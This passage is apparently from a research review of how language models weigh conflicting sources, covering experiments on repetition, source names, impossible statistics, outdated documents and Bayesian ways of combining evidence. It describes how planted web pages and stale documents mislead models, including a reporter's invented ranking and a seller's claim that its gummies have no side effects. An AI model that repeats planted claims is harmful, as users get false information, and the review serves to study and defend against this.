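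Machine-written posts make these problems worse. Different wording used to be a fair sign of different authors, but one person can now generate dozens of posts in different styles. Posts from the same language model are also likely to share its errors. Posts from different models are only partly independent, because developers often train their models on similar text. Sasahara and colleagues cite tests in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on between 16% and 38% of multiple-choice questions. Some of those disagreements were between two wrong answers, so the figures do not measure how independent the models' errors were.

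Google closed part of its bug bounty because of automated submissions, even though it employs people to check the reports. An ordinary forum has only volunteers and votes to check its posts.

AI involvement alone is not a good reason to reject a post. As with the bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied, a demonstration matters more than who wrote it up. A sensible test for a forum post is therefore whether it describes a trial that somebody ran and others could repeat. Language models need this test more than most readers do, because repeated claims, or even a single planted blog post, can sway them.

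The table applies the formula to ten posts that agree. The correlations are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose somewhat different ones.

| How the ten posts came about | Assumed r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people tried the tip on different projects with different tools | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Ten people tried it with the same tool, following the same guide | 0.3 | 2.7 |
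| Ten people formed a view from the same news and discussion | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Ten people repeated one blog post, and a few checked it briefly | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| One person or program wrote all ten | 1 | 1 |

More posts from the same forum soon add little. At r = 0.5, an eleventh post raises the effective number by about 0.015, whereas an equally reliable report from someone whose errors are unrelated to the forum's would raise it by 1. A model with time for one more search should usually look outside the forum.

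## How do language models weigh sources today?

In most experiments, language models weigh a source by its name, its style and how often its claim appears. They make much less use of the claim's age or of errors in its numbers.

The most tightly controlled experiment, *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers took 373 invented people, organisations, buildings and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters location, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Because the entities were fictional, no model could have learned the answers in training.

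In each test, a model saw two tables that disagreed and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each answer, first with no sources named and then with an invented source attached to each table. The source preference is the difference:

source preference = probability of A with sources − probability of A without sources

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If that rises to 62% when A is attributed to a government office and B to a social media user, the model's preference for the government source is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any preference the model already had for A. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

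The models mostly agreed on the ranking described earlier, from government to newspapers to individuals, and placed social media users at the bottom with other individuals. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a claim with a source to one without. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while an academic title made only a small difference. None of the invented individuals had a stated connection to the subject, so the experiment can't show how a model would treat a maintainer who writes about their own software.

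Most models also picked a side when they had little reason to. The researchers added a third option, "Can't be answered", and nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less.

Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably show how it will behave. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually expressed the same preferences more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they reversed a preference they had shown in the task.

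### Repetition can outweigh reputation

Showing a claim twice was enough to overturn the models' ranking of sources. The researchers set one government source against social media in three ways and measured how much the extra support shifted the models' preferences.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 34 points | Social media |
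| One user, whose table appears twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6 points | Government |

Adding a second user had little effect unless the text also appeared again, and repeating the text without a second user had almost the full effect. The models therefore responded more to the number of copies than to the number of people behind them. A reader who cared about independent sources would give more weight to the number of people.

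Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not fully restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the unmodified model gave when it appeared once. They also trained the copy to stay close to the unmodified model on tables without repetition.

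The researchers retrained a copy of the model on examples involving newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources it had not seen in training. They also prompted it to consider credibility. Repeating an unattributed claim moved the original model 45.9 points away from the government's version, but with the retraining and the prompt the shift was 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for the government over an unnamed source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of its original size. When the competing source was social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3% and the preference for the government grew slightly.

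The retrained model distinguished less between a claim made once and the same claim made by two users, so it would probably give too little extra weight to a second person who had checked the fact separately. Copies on the web also differ in wording, and nobody has shown that the retraining works on paraphrases.

### When a weak source has no rival

Models handle a weak source much worse when nothing contradicts it. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, in styles ranging from an encyclopedia and a newspaper to Reddit, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts. When a reliable document and an unreliable one disagreed, models that reason before answering mostly followed the reliable one.

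In another test, the only document that answered the question was unreliable. The prompt told the models to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy and to decline if they were unsure. Every model still gave the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. The models could identify the better sources when asked, but they failed to use that ability when answering. All of them relied on Reddit more than on the other unreliable sources. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

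The same weakness may explain the result of a test that Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, ran in February 2026. He published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Few people had written about the subject, so his page had almost no competition.

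Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini copied the page almost word for word, but Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Claude may have judged the page better, or it may not have found it yet. When Gizmodo asked later, Google's summary said no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating. After some prodding, ChatGPT traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source.

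A reporter at Business Insider then tried and failed to take the title with her own article. Germain suggests that his claim had an advantage because other pages had already repeated it, including his BBC article, which called it false. This resembles the repetition effect, although his pages may just have ranked higher in the search results.

One reporter's test found that a single post can be enough to make chatbots repeat a planted claim on an obscure subject, though one test can't show how often this happens. Sellers have noticed this weakness, and Gizmodo reports that a maker of cannabis gummies got AI to describe its products as free from side effects.

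### Famous names on research papers

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models chose between research papers with the same content but different journals or conferences attached. The models chose a paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, and 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. This is sensible, since a medical journal's reviewers know more about medicine. But for papers on computational linguistics, the models also ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a leading conference on machine translation, which makes less sense.

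Khan and colleagues told the models not to favour any news outlet, but this made little difference and sometimes strengthened the models' preference for certain outlets. They used 3,855 news events, each with an article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They did not try the instruction on research papers.

Telling a model what to look for has worked better. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose an Amazon seller and prioritise price, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found that telling five models that an online shop's web address had no bearing on its prices barely changed their choices, but telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced their preference for its rival by between 7 and 23 percentage points.

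Song and colleagues also came closest to comparing papers, preprints, blogs and forums directly. They gave twelve models 2,536 requests for research papers. The models searched the live web and picked the results they would show the user, based on each result's title, extract and web address. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged how well each result met the request. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

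The table gives preference scores for some of the sites that appeared most often. A score of +10 means that models chose a site's results 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

| Site | What it mainly holds | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology | Reviewed papers on language technology | +30 | +16 to +47 |
| arXiv | Preprints | +26 | +16 to +34 |
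| NeurIPS | Reviewed conference papers | +23 | +13 to +34 |
| ScienceDirect | Journal articles | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Medium | Blog posts | −16 | −26 to −5 |
| Reddit | Forum threads | −28 | −38 to −21 |

These scores do not show that models believe preprints as much as reviewed papers, or that they disbelieve blogs. The users had asked for papers, so a blog post was the wrong kind of answer however well it covered the topic. Also, many arXiv preprints are versions of papers that a conference later accepted.

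The site's name itself affected which result the models chose. When Song and colleagues swapped the addresses of two results but kept their text, all twelve models chose the same text more often under a preferred address, by about 9 to 21 percentage points. A preferred name could also make up for a worse match. In some pairs, a result from a preferred site met one requirement fewer than a result from a site the models tended to avoid. When a model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse match between 48% and 70% of the time. When the worse match came from the avoided site instead, models chose it at most 9% of the time.

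The models agreed much less about individual blogs. For example, two OpenAI models avoided eugeneyan.com, a machine-learning engineer's blog, while one Llama model favoured it and nine others showed no clear preference. These scores are uncertain because an individual blog appears in few searches. But a model that judges sources by their web address has little information about most practitioners, and on a shared site such as Medium it can't distinguish an experienced engineer from a marketer.

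A source's name seems to matter most when the text leaves out information. In the shopping tests, some models treated a familiar shop as cheap when its listing gave no price, and adding the price weakened the preference for familiar shops in all five models tested. A practitioner who states the software version, the date and the number of attempts might therefore be discounted less for an unfamiliar address, though nobody has tested this.

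### Numbers that cannot be right

A source can also gain influence by looking rigorous. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models on invented workplace conversations about customer retention, advertising returns and the prevalence of a disease. In each conversation, four sources gave estimates, and one disagreed with the others. The researchers varied how that source supported its figure.

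They measured its influence with the source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's figure − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one conversation, the others put retention at about 82%, an analyst put it at 49%, and the model settled on 52% to 55%. The midpoint of that range gives an index of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.86, so the analyst had most of the influence.

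The analyst's statistics were impossible. The margin in the message, 48.97% to 49.03%, was 0.06 points wide, while a sample of 2,400 customers would give one about 4 points wide. The model called the margin suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight.

On average, a bare claim had little influence on the models, but a description of a sound method moved them most of the way towards the dissenter's view. Adding valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics had about 74% of that extra effect, although a careful reader would have disregarded them. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no influence.

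When asked to review the statistics of a claim shown alone, the models found some of the errors easily. All six identified the impossible margin in the customer retention example at least 95% of the time. Five of the six usually caught the implausibly high correlation in the disease example, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model found the error in the advertising example more than 23% of the time. So the gap between recognising an error and acting on it is clear for customer retention and mostly clear for disease, but the models may not have recognised the advertising error at all.

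Pradhan and Goley then tried different prompts. Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. Telling them to check whether the statistics were consistent made most of them trust both the impossible figures and the valid ones less. Even with a checklist that named the exact errors, no model rejected only the bad evidence.

A likely explanation is that the models' internal activity stops reflecting which numbers are valid once several sources compete. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read this activity in two open models. When a claim appeared alone, the classifiers distinguished valid from impossible statistics fairly well, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the four-source conversation they scored 0.52 and 0.56. The activity still reflected whether a source described a proper method. If it no longer reflects whether the numbers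 are possible, an instruction to be suspicious can only make the models discount anything that looks statistical.

This explanation may not fit every model. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 and 0.18, so both models distinguished between the two kinds of statistics to some extent. Qwen's index rose for both kinds, but more for the valid ones.

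Newer models have a similar gap between what they can judge and what they write. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested models on 40 research questions that nobody had studied until a recent set of papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models tended to make these questions sound partly studied and to overstate what related papers had established. When Zyskind supplied papers that answered a question, the models recognised this in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

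The error therefore favours the formal literature. A model asked about something only practitioners have noticed could wrongly imply that researchers have already examined it. GPT-6 Astra can make the necessary judgement, since its rate of plain statements rose from 8% to 95% when the answer was built from separate checks.

### Old documents and new dates

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested whether models detect outdated evidence. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. They first found questions that a model answered correctly from memory, then gave the model a short statement of the old guidance.

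Without an instruction to trust the statement, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When the models were told to follow the document, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. Under that instruction, the rate was lowest on software questions, at 17% to 35%, and reached 91% in medicine. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers given by GPT-5.5, a strong model.

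For 50 of the changes, the researchers then showed the models the old guidance with the question dated either before or after the change. The date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model gave the right answer for both dates in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

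A research paper can't supply this information, because its authors don't know when their result will become outdated. A model reading the paper has only the publication date as a clue, and that kind of clue barely helped in this experiment.

Dates can also influence models when they should not. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up, shifting the average year of the top ten by up to 4.78 years.

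These findings are compatible. A model may choose the newer of two documents when the search returns both, but still follow an old one when the search returns nothing else. It has not determined in either case whether the claim still holds.

### Comparisons nobody seems to have made

A search found no study that directly tested how much models believe the same claim when it comes from a peer-reviewed paper, a preprint, a practitioner's blog or a forum. Song and colleagues measured which results models would show to a user, Khan and colleagues compared journals and conferences with one another, and the individuals in *Whose Facts Win?* had no relevant experience.

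The search also found no test of whether models discount a study because it examined an old AI system. Ahmed and colleagues used official guidance, where a new rule clearly replaces an old one, but an outdated paper usually has no such replacement.

There is little scholarly evidence on which sources AI search products cite. According to *Whose Facts Win?*, earlier work found that political bias strongly affects which news articles models cite. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) lists 77 comments from reviewers on web sources they had flagged. One objected that an article cited no sources, and another wanted peer-reviewed papers for a question of fact. Neither paper gives the share of citations that go to papers, preprints, blogs and forums. The search results returned to Song and colleagues' models are a partial substitute. When users asked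 for papers, 11.5% of the results came from arXiv, 3.9% from Medium and 2.0% from Reddit. Those figures come from one search service, and the shares for a question about a programming tool could be very different.

Most of these experiments used small models or ones that now have successors, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Newer models will not necessarily weigh sources better. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models that reason before answering were harder to mislead. But Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in the newer Qwen and Llama models. Across the 22 models that Zyskind compared, the more capable ones judged the state of research more accurately, but their answers differed more from that judgement.

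## How should conflicting sources be combined into one answer?

Doctors, encyclopedia editors and search companies already have written rules for combining conflicting sources. None of these rules suits a field that changes within months, but a model could use something from each.

### Rules that people already use

Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Under *Core GRADE 4* (2025), randomised trials start at high and other studies of treatments start at low. Reviewers then lower the level for problems such as bias, or raise it if a well-run non-randomised study found a large effect.

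Reviewers can also lower the level of certainty for indirectness, a mismatch between the question and the best available studies. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) covers mismatches in the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. A study of an outdated system has a mismatch in the treatment. For example, blood-sugar monitors for people with diabetes have changed so much since the late 1990s that guideline panels either exclude studies of obsolete devices or keep them at a lower level of certainty.

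Laboratory evidence is normally less secure than a trial, but it can deserve more weight when the trials are out of date. Two antibody treatments for COVID-19 reduced deaths in trials in 2020 and 2021, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then changed the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to. Nobody had run a trial against omicron, but in laboratory tests the antibodies neutralised it much less effectively. The guideline panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments. It relied on the laboratory tests because they concerned the current virus, while the trial results, though still accurate, concerned earlier variants.

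GRADE's defaults are less suitable for a fast-moving field. Guyatt and colleagues advise against lowering the quality rating of evidence for most differences between the patients studied and the patients in question, because a treatment's relative effect is usually similar across groups. Successive language models often differ a great deal, so for claims about what AI can do, it is safer to presume that the difference matters. The deductions are also small. Reviewers usually take off one level for indirectness and occasionally two, so a trial of a discontinued chatbot would fall from high to moderate or low. Clinical experience counts as very low quality evidence, so the old trial would still outrank the testimony of a doctor who uses the current version every day.

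Two other GRADE practices would help a model. Guyatt and colleagues criticise panels that report "no evidence" when they have only indirect evidence or clinical experience. A model makes the same mistake if it concludes that nothing is known because it found no paper. Guyatt and colleagues are also wary of surrogate outcomes, such as bone density in place of fractures, and a benchmark score is likewise a surrogate for whether a tool helps the person using it.

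Wikipedia's editors generally avoid self-published work such as personal blogs, but their policy makes an exception for established experts whom reliable, independent publishers have already published in the same field. This sensibly bases trust on the person and subject rather than the medium. In a fast-moving field, however, it favours people who published about earlier systems over people who use the current ones but have never published. The policy also advises caution on the grounds that an independent source will probably have published anything worth including, but independent sources are less likely to have covered a change from last month.

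Google pays people to rate search results and uses the ratings to test changes to its search engine. Since December 2022, it has instructed raters to consider first-hand experience as well as expertise, authoritativeness and trust, so a reviewer gets credit for having used the product. But raters see only signs of experience on the page, and a language model can now write a convincing account of work that nobody did. The guidelines also cover only the quality of pages, so they don't help decide between two good pages that disagree.

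### One probability from a paper and ten posts

None of these rules produces a probability, but a short calculation can. Suppose somebody asks in December 2026 whether an AI agent can move a company's records from one database program to another without help. A search returns a careful paper in which agents usually failed, and ten recent forum posts by programmers who say that agents now usually succeed. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

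The model should first write down a precise claim with a date, because this resolves many conflicts. If the paper tested large company systems and the posts describe hobby projects, both may be right and the user needs two answers. If they describe the same kind of work, as this example assumes, the claim is that the best agents available in December 2026 fail at most such moves.

Let b be the model's belief in the claim before it reads any of these sources. With nothing to go on, b = 0.5. Let r be the chance that the paper's finding was right when the researchers made it, and s the chance that the finding still applies. After the model reads the paper, the probability of the claim is:

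P = s × r + (1 − s) × b

If the finding still applies, the claim is as likely to be true as the finding was to be right, so P = r when the paper certainly still applies (s = 1). If the finding no longer applies, the paper provides no evidence and the model uses b, so P = b when the paper certainly doesn't apply (s = 0).

A careful measurement on a large test deserves an r of about 0.9. The value of s is harder to choose, because nobody has measured how long such findings last. One way to stay consistent from claim to claim is to assume a half-life, the time in which half of all findings of a certain kind stop applying. With a half-life of one year, a finding about systems that were current 16 months ago has s = 0.5^(16/12), or about 0.4. The age should run from the date of the systems tested, not from publication. Then:

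P = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66

Next, the model should reduce the ten posts to independent reports. If the authors formed their views from the same news and discussion, the formula for correlated sources makes the ten worth about 1.8. Suppose each post is twice as likely to appear if agents now usually succeed as it is if they still usually fail, a likelihood ratio of 2 against the claim. Together the posts divide the odds by 2^1.8, or about 3.5:

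odds after the paper = 0.66 / 0.34 = 1.94

odds after the posts = 1.94 / 3.5 = 0.55

probability = 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.36

The model should therefore assign about a 36% chance that agents still usually fail and a 64% chance that they usually succeed. Counting the posts as ten independent witnesses would divide the odds of failure by 2^10, or 1,024, and reduce the chance that they usually fail to about 0.2%. The model would then be almost certain that agents usually succeed, based on what may be little more than one conversation.

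Multiplying the odds also assumes the posts are independent of the paper. If some posts only react to the paper, or if the paper's evidence came from the forum, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

### Which inputs matter most

The table varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed. With an even prior, the likelihood ratio's range corresponds to a starting confidence of 55% to 75% in a practitioner's claim about what usually happens in their field. The other ranges are judgements.

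| Input | Range | Chance that agents still usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of posts | 1 to 5.3 | 49% to 5% |
| Belief without the paper, b | 0.2 to 0.8 | 21% to 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of each post | 1.2 to 3 | 58% to 21% |
| Chance that the finding still applies, s | 0.1 to 0.8 | 25% to 57% |
| Chance that the finding was right, r | 0.7 to 0.99 | 28% to 40% |

The number of independent posts affects the answer most, and the chance that the paper was right affects it least, although arguments about peer review are usually about that chance. If the source were a preprint and r fell from 0.90 to 0.85, the answer would move only from 36% to 34%. A model would do better to check whether the ten programmers ran their own tests.

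The value of r matters so little here because the formula weights r by s and b by 1 − s. With s = 0.4, raising r by 10 points raises P by 4 points, while raising b by 10 points raises P by 6. For a paper about current systems with s = 0.9, the same changes would raise P by 9 points and 1 point respectively, so the quality of the study would matter much more than the model's earlier belief.

The value of b should also be chosen more carefully than it was in the example. Since newer systems usually improve on older ones, b should be below 0.5 for a reported failure. With b = 0.2, the probability after the paper is 0.48 and the final answer is 21%. For a reported success, b should usually be above 0.5 for the same reason. However, a model must not use the forum posts to set b, or it will count them twice.

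### Is the arithmetic worth doing?

GRADE's developers considered a similar approach for surrogate outcomes, in which reviewers would make numerical assumptions and model the likely effect on patients. Guyatt and colleagues left it out of their core method because they expected it to be only marginally more rigorous. Their objection applies to some extent here too, because every input in the example is a judgement and the result looks more exact than it is.

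Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), however, note in *Knowledge through social networks* that someone who misjudges the strength of evidence will still approach the truth if they get its direction right, the pieces are independent and there is plenty of evidence. Forum posts are often not independent, and the arithmetic helps most in those cases because "several programmers disagree" could describe either the 36% or the 0.2%.

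Language models also seem to need the explicit steps, because they don't reliably make the right adjustment on their own. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma models questions with four possible answers, along with a hint from a source of stated accuracy. By Bayes' rule, a source that is right 70% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, should multiply the odds of its answer by 3 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 7. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance and should leave the odds unchanged. The models' responses did not match Bayes' rule across the nine accuracies tested.

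A model that can tell which source is more reliable may still not use that knowledge when it answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), swapping the sources' track records changed one Qwen model's choices by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect was no larger when the model had correctly identified the more reliable source.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to treat the problem as Bayesian updating and to update "significantly" for highly reliable sources, "moderately" for moderately reliable ones and "minimally" for the rest. The prompt doesn't specify how large these updates should be, and it has no step to account for a claim's age or for copied claims. A prompt based on the calculation above would ask the model to state s, r, b, the likelihood ratio and the effective number before it answers, so that a user could see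 which assumption to dispute.

### When the source's reliability is itself uncertain

The calculation assumes the likelihood ratio of a post is known, but a model often has no information on whether the author is reliable. The content of the post can help with this. If a stranger says that a program can shrink any file without losing information, which is mathematically impossible, the stranger's other claims become less believable.

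Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a simple way to calculate a combined answer from conflicting sources. In its simplest form, their model assumes that reliable sources always report the truth and unreliable ones answer at random. When a source asserts a claim, the reader updates both the probability that the claim is true and the probability that the source is reliable.

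chance of hearing the claim = trust × belief + (1 − trust) × 0.5

new trust = trust × belief / chance of hearing the claim

new belief = belief × (trust + (1 − trust) × 0.5) / chance of hearing the claim

Suppose a model gives an unfamiliar blogger a 60% chance of being reliable, and the blogger makes a claim that the model considers only 10% likely. Assume a reliable blogger would make the claim if and only if it were true, while an unreliable one would make it half the time, whether or not it were true. The chance of hearing the claim is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26. Trust in the blogger falls from 60% to 0.06 / 0.26, or 23%, but belief in the claim rises from 10% to 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.26, or 31%.

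If a second blogger with the same starting trust independently makes the same claim, belief in the claim rises to 64% and trust in the first blogger recovers to 48%. A third raises belief to 88% and trust in the first blogger to 66%, higher than at the start. An early report of a surprising change would follow this path if it were true and others had seen the change for themselves. Copies of the first post should not raise belief or trust in this way.

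People reason broadly as Bovens and Hartmann's model describes. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for the model when they tested how people revise their trust in sources that are independent or share a background. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge expected claims, such as that drinking plenty of fluids helps a severe cough, and unexpected ones, such as that Valium helps. Expected claims improved the source's standing in both experiments that measured this, while unexpected claims lowered it in one and had an inconclusive result in the repeat.

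Collins and colleagues also describe a model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere in which a reader who thinks a source is wrong more often than right takes its claim as evidence for the opposite. A buyer might treat a used-car dealer's recommendation this way. Similarly, hearing a claim from an unreliable source made the participants believe it less.

For language models, Bovens and Hartmann's version is safer. At worst, the model ignores a practitioner it distrusts. In the other version, an honest post about an unexpected change could make a sceptical model more confident that nothing has changed.

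### Does this let a model dismiss whatever it does not believe?

A reader who judges sources by how plausible their claims seem, and who starts with a false belief, will distrust everyone who contradicts it and then have even less reason to change it. Language models are especially vulnerable to this, since a practitioner's news will often seem implausible only because it is more recent than their training text.

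Simulations suggest that the danger is real. Hahn and colleagues modelled groups of agents that received mostly accurate evidence about a single claim over 50 rounds. Some agents used Olsson's model to revise their trust in a source according to how expected each report was, while others always assumed that a source was right 66% of the time. Revising trust made surprisingly little difference to accuracy.

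Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. Among agents that didn't communicate, some groups that revised their trust polarised, but no groups with fixed trust did. Communication made polarisation more common for both kinds of agent and had a larger effect than the method of assigning trust, so fixed trust does not prevent polarisation. In *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, Henderson and Gebharter (2021) argue that two people can also diverge on the same evidence just because they started with different trust in its sources. Two language models with different initial trust in each type of source could presumably diverge in the same way.

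Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call some earlier results for Olsson's model "disastrous". Isolated agents that revised their trust did slightly worse than agents that didn't, even when the evidence was reliable. Revising trust helped somewhat when the agents' starting beliefs matched how often the claim was really true, but errors remained large under many conditions. The method therefore depends on the reader already knowing something accurate about the subject.

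The order of the evidence also matters in this model. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and trusts two sources, A and B, equally. A supports the claim, B denies it, and then each reports once more. Although the evidence is balanced, under the equations and starting values that von Sydow and colleagues use, the reader ends at about 55% in favour if A goes first and 45% if B does. When A goes first, the reader already leans towards A by the time B reports, so the reader finds B implausible and trusts it less. A language model that revised its trust page by page would favour whichever side the search engine listed first. It could avoid this by calculating the effect of all the reports together.

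The best reply to the objection is to judge sources by outcomes where they exist. Hahn and colleagues compare this to trying a new pregnancy test on many women and later recording who was pregnant. The resulting estimate of the test's accuracy does not depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

People can learn a source's reliability from feedback. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) had 123 adults read reports from invented news stations about which of two policies was better, and then told them the truth. The participants learned to follow a helpful station, largely ignore a random one and reverse the advice of one that was usually wrong. They had more trouble with a slanted station, especially in a second version of the task where the feedback was unreliable.

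The slanted station is a useful model of a software vendor. Each of its experts endorsed blue 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better. An endorsement of blue had a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 in favour of blue, while an endorsement of green had a ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 in favour of green. A vendor's admission that its product fails at something should likewise count for more than its praise for the product, a difference that a single trust score for the vendor could not represent.

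Many claims have no outcome yet, and many practitioners have no record to check. A model can still limit the resulting errors by acknowledging its uncertainty. In Bovens and Hartmann's equations, a claim that the model considers 50% likely leaves its trust in the source unchanged. If a claim concerns developments in a fast-moving subject after the end of the model's training text, the model should therefore move its starting probability towards 50% before it reads the post. It then has little reason to lower its trust in the author. A claim that contradicts something stable, such as the claim that a program can shrink any file, should still lower that trust, regardless of when it was made.

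### Two engineering shortcuts

Search software could apply a simpler method before the model sees any pages. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each page's similarity to the question by a fixed trust score for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for user posts. The researchers chose these scores themselves rather than learning them from data.

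A test of the method used 10 questions and a collection of 120 health documents. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but "relevant" meant only that a document was on the right topic, so the result doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. The collection contained ten deliberately misleading documents, all with low trust scores. Their share of the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions. The method was even less effective against misleading documents with false labels that raised their scores.

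In a fast-moving field, these weights could rank the best evidence too low. A blog post that matched a question perfectly would score 1 × 0.50 = 0.50, and a paper with a similarity of 0.53 would beat it. The score doesn't depend on date, so that paper could describe a system that no longer exists. Feedback might not correct the weights either. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon simulated a system that adjusted its scores after each question, no blog reached the top five, so the weight for blogs stayed at 0.50 and the system had no way to detect whether that was too low.

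Even with better values, one score per source type would be too crude. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work that identifies this as a core limitation of overall ratings, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. A maintainer, for example, is an excellent source on the reports they receive but an ordinary one on the economics of software. It would probably be better to retrieve the closest matches from each source type and have the model decide how much to trust them after reading them, though nobody seems to have tested this.

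The other shortcut scores each document by its agreement with the rest. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, convert documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure the distances between them. They assume that each document departs from the truth in its own way, so that the distance between two documents is the sum of their distances from the truth. With three documents, the distances between them are then enough to calculate how far each one is from the truth:

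distance of A from the truth = ½ × (distance AB + distance AC − distance BC)

A document's credibility is 1 divided by this distance. In most of the tests, giving the model these scores improved its answers. A small Mistral model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.3% on one set of questions, though a Gemma model's accuracy fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on another.

The assumption fails when documents copy one another. Suppose A and B are near copies with a distance of 0.2 between them, and C is an independent report at a distance of 4 from both. The formula estimates A's distance from the truth as ½ × (0.2 + 4 − 4) = 0.1 and C's as ½ × (4 + 4 − 0.2) = 3.9. The copies each get a credibility of 10 and the independent report gets about 0.26, even if the copies repeat a mistake. Adila and colleagues did not test copying, but they did replace correct answers with wrong ones in 20% to 80% of the documents.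 Correct and corrupted documents became harder to tell apart as the share of corrupted ones rose.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare. Such failures may be common after a sudden change in a fast-moving field, when most pages still describe the old situation. The first practitioner to notice the change would disagree with nearly all of them and receive the lowest score. Grouping copies and near-copies before measuring agreement would help with repeated text, but not with many independently written pages that are all out of date.

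### Wording the answer

Medicine has a standard vocabulary for uncertain results. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* explains that reviewers who follow GRADE write that a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. At the lowest level, they call the effects "very uncertain".

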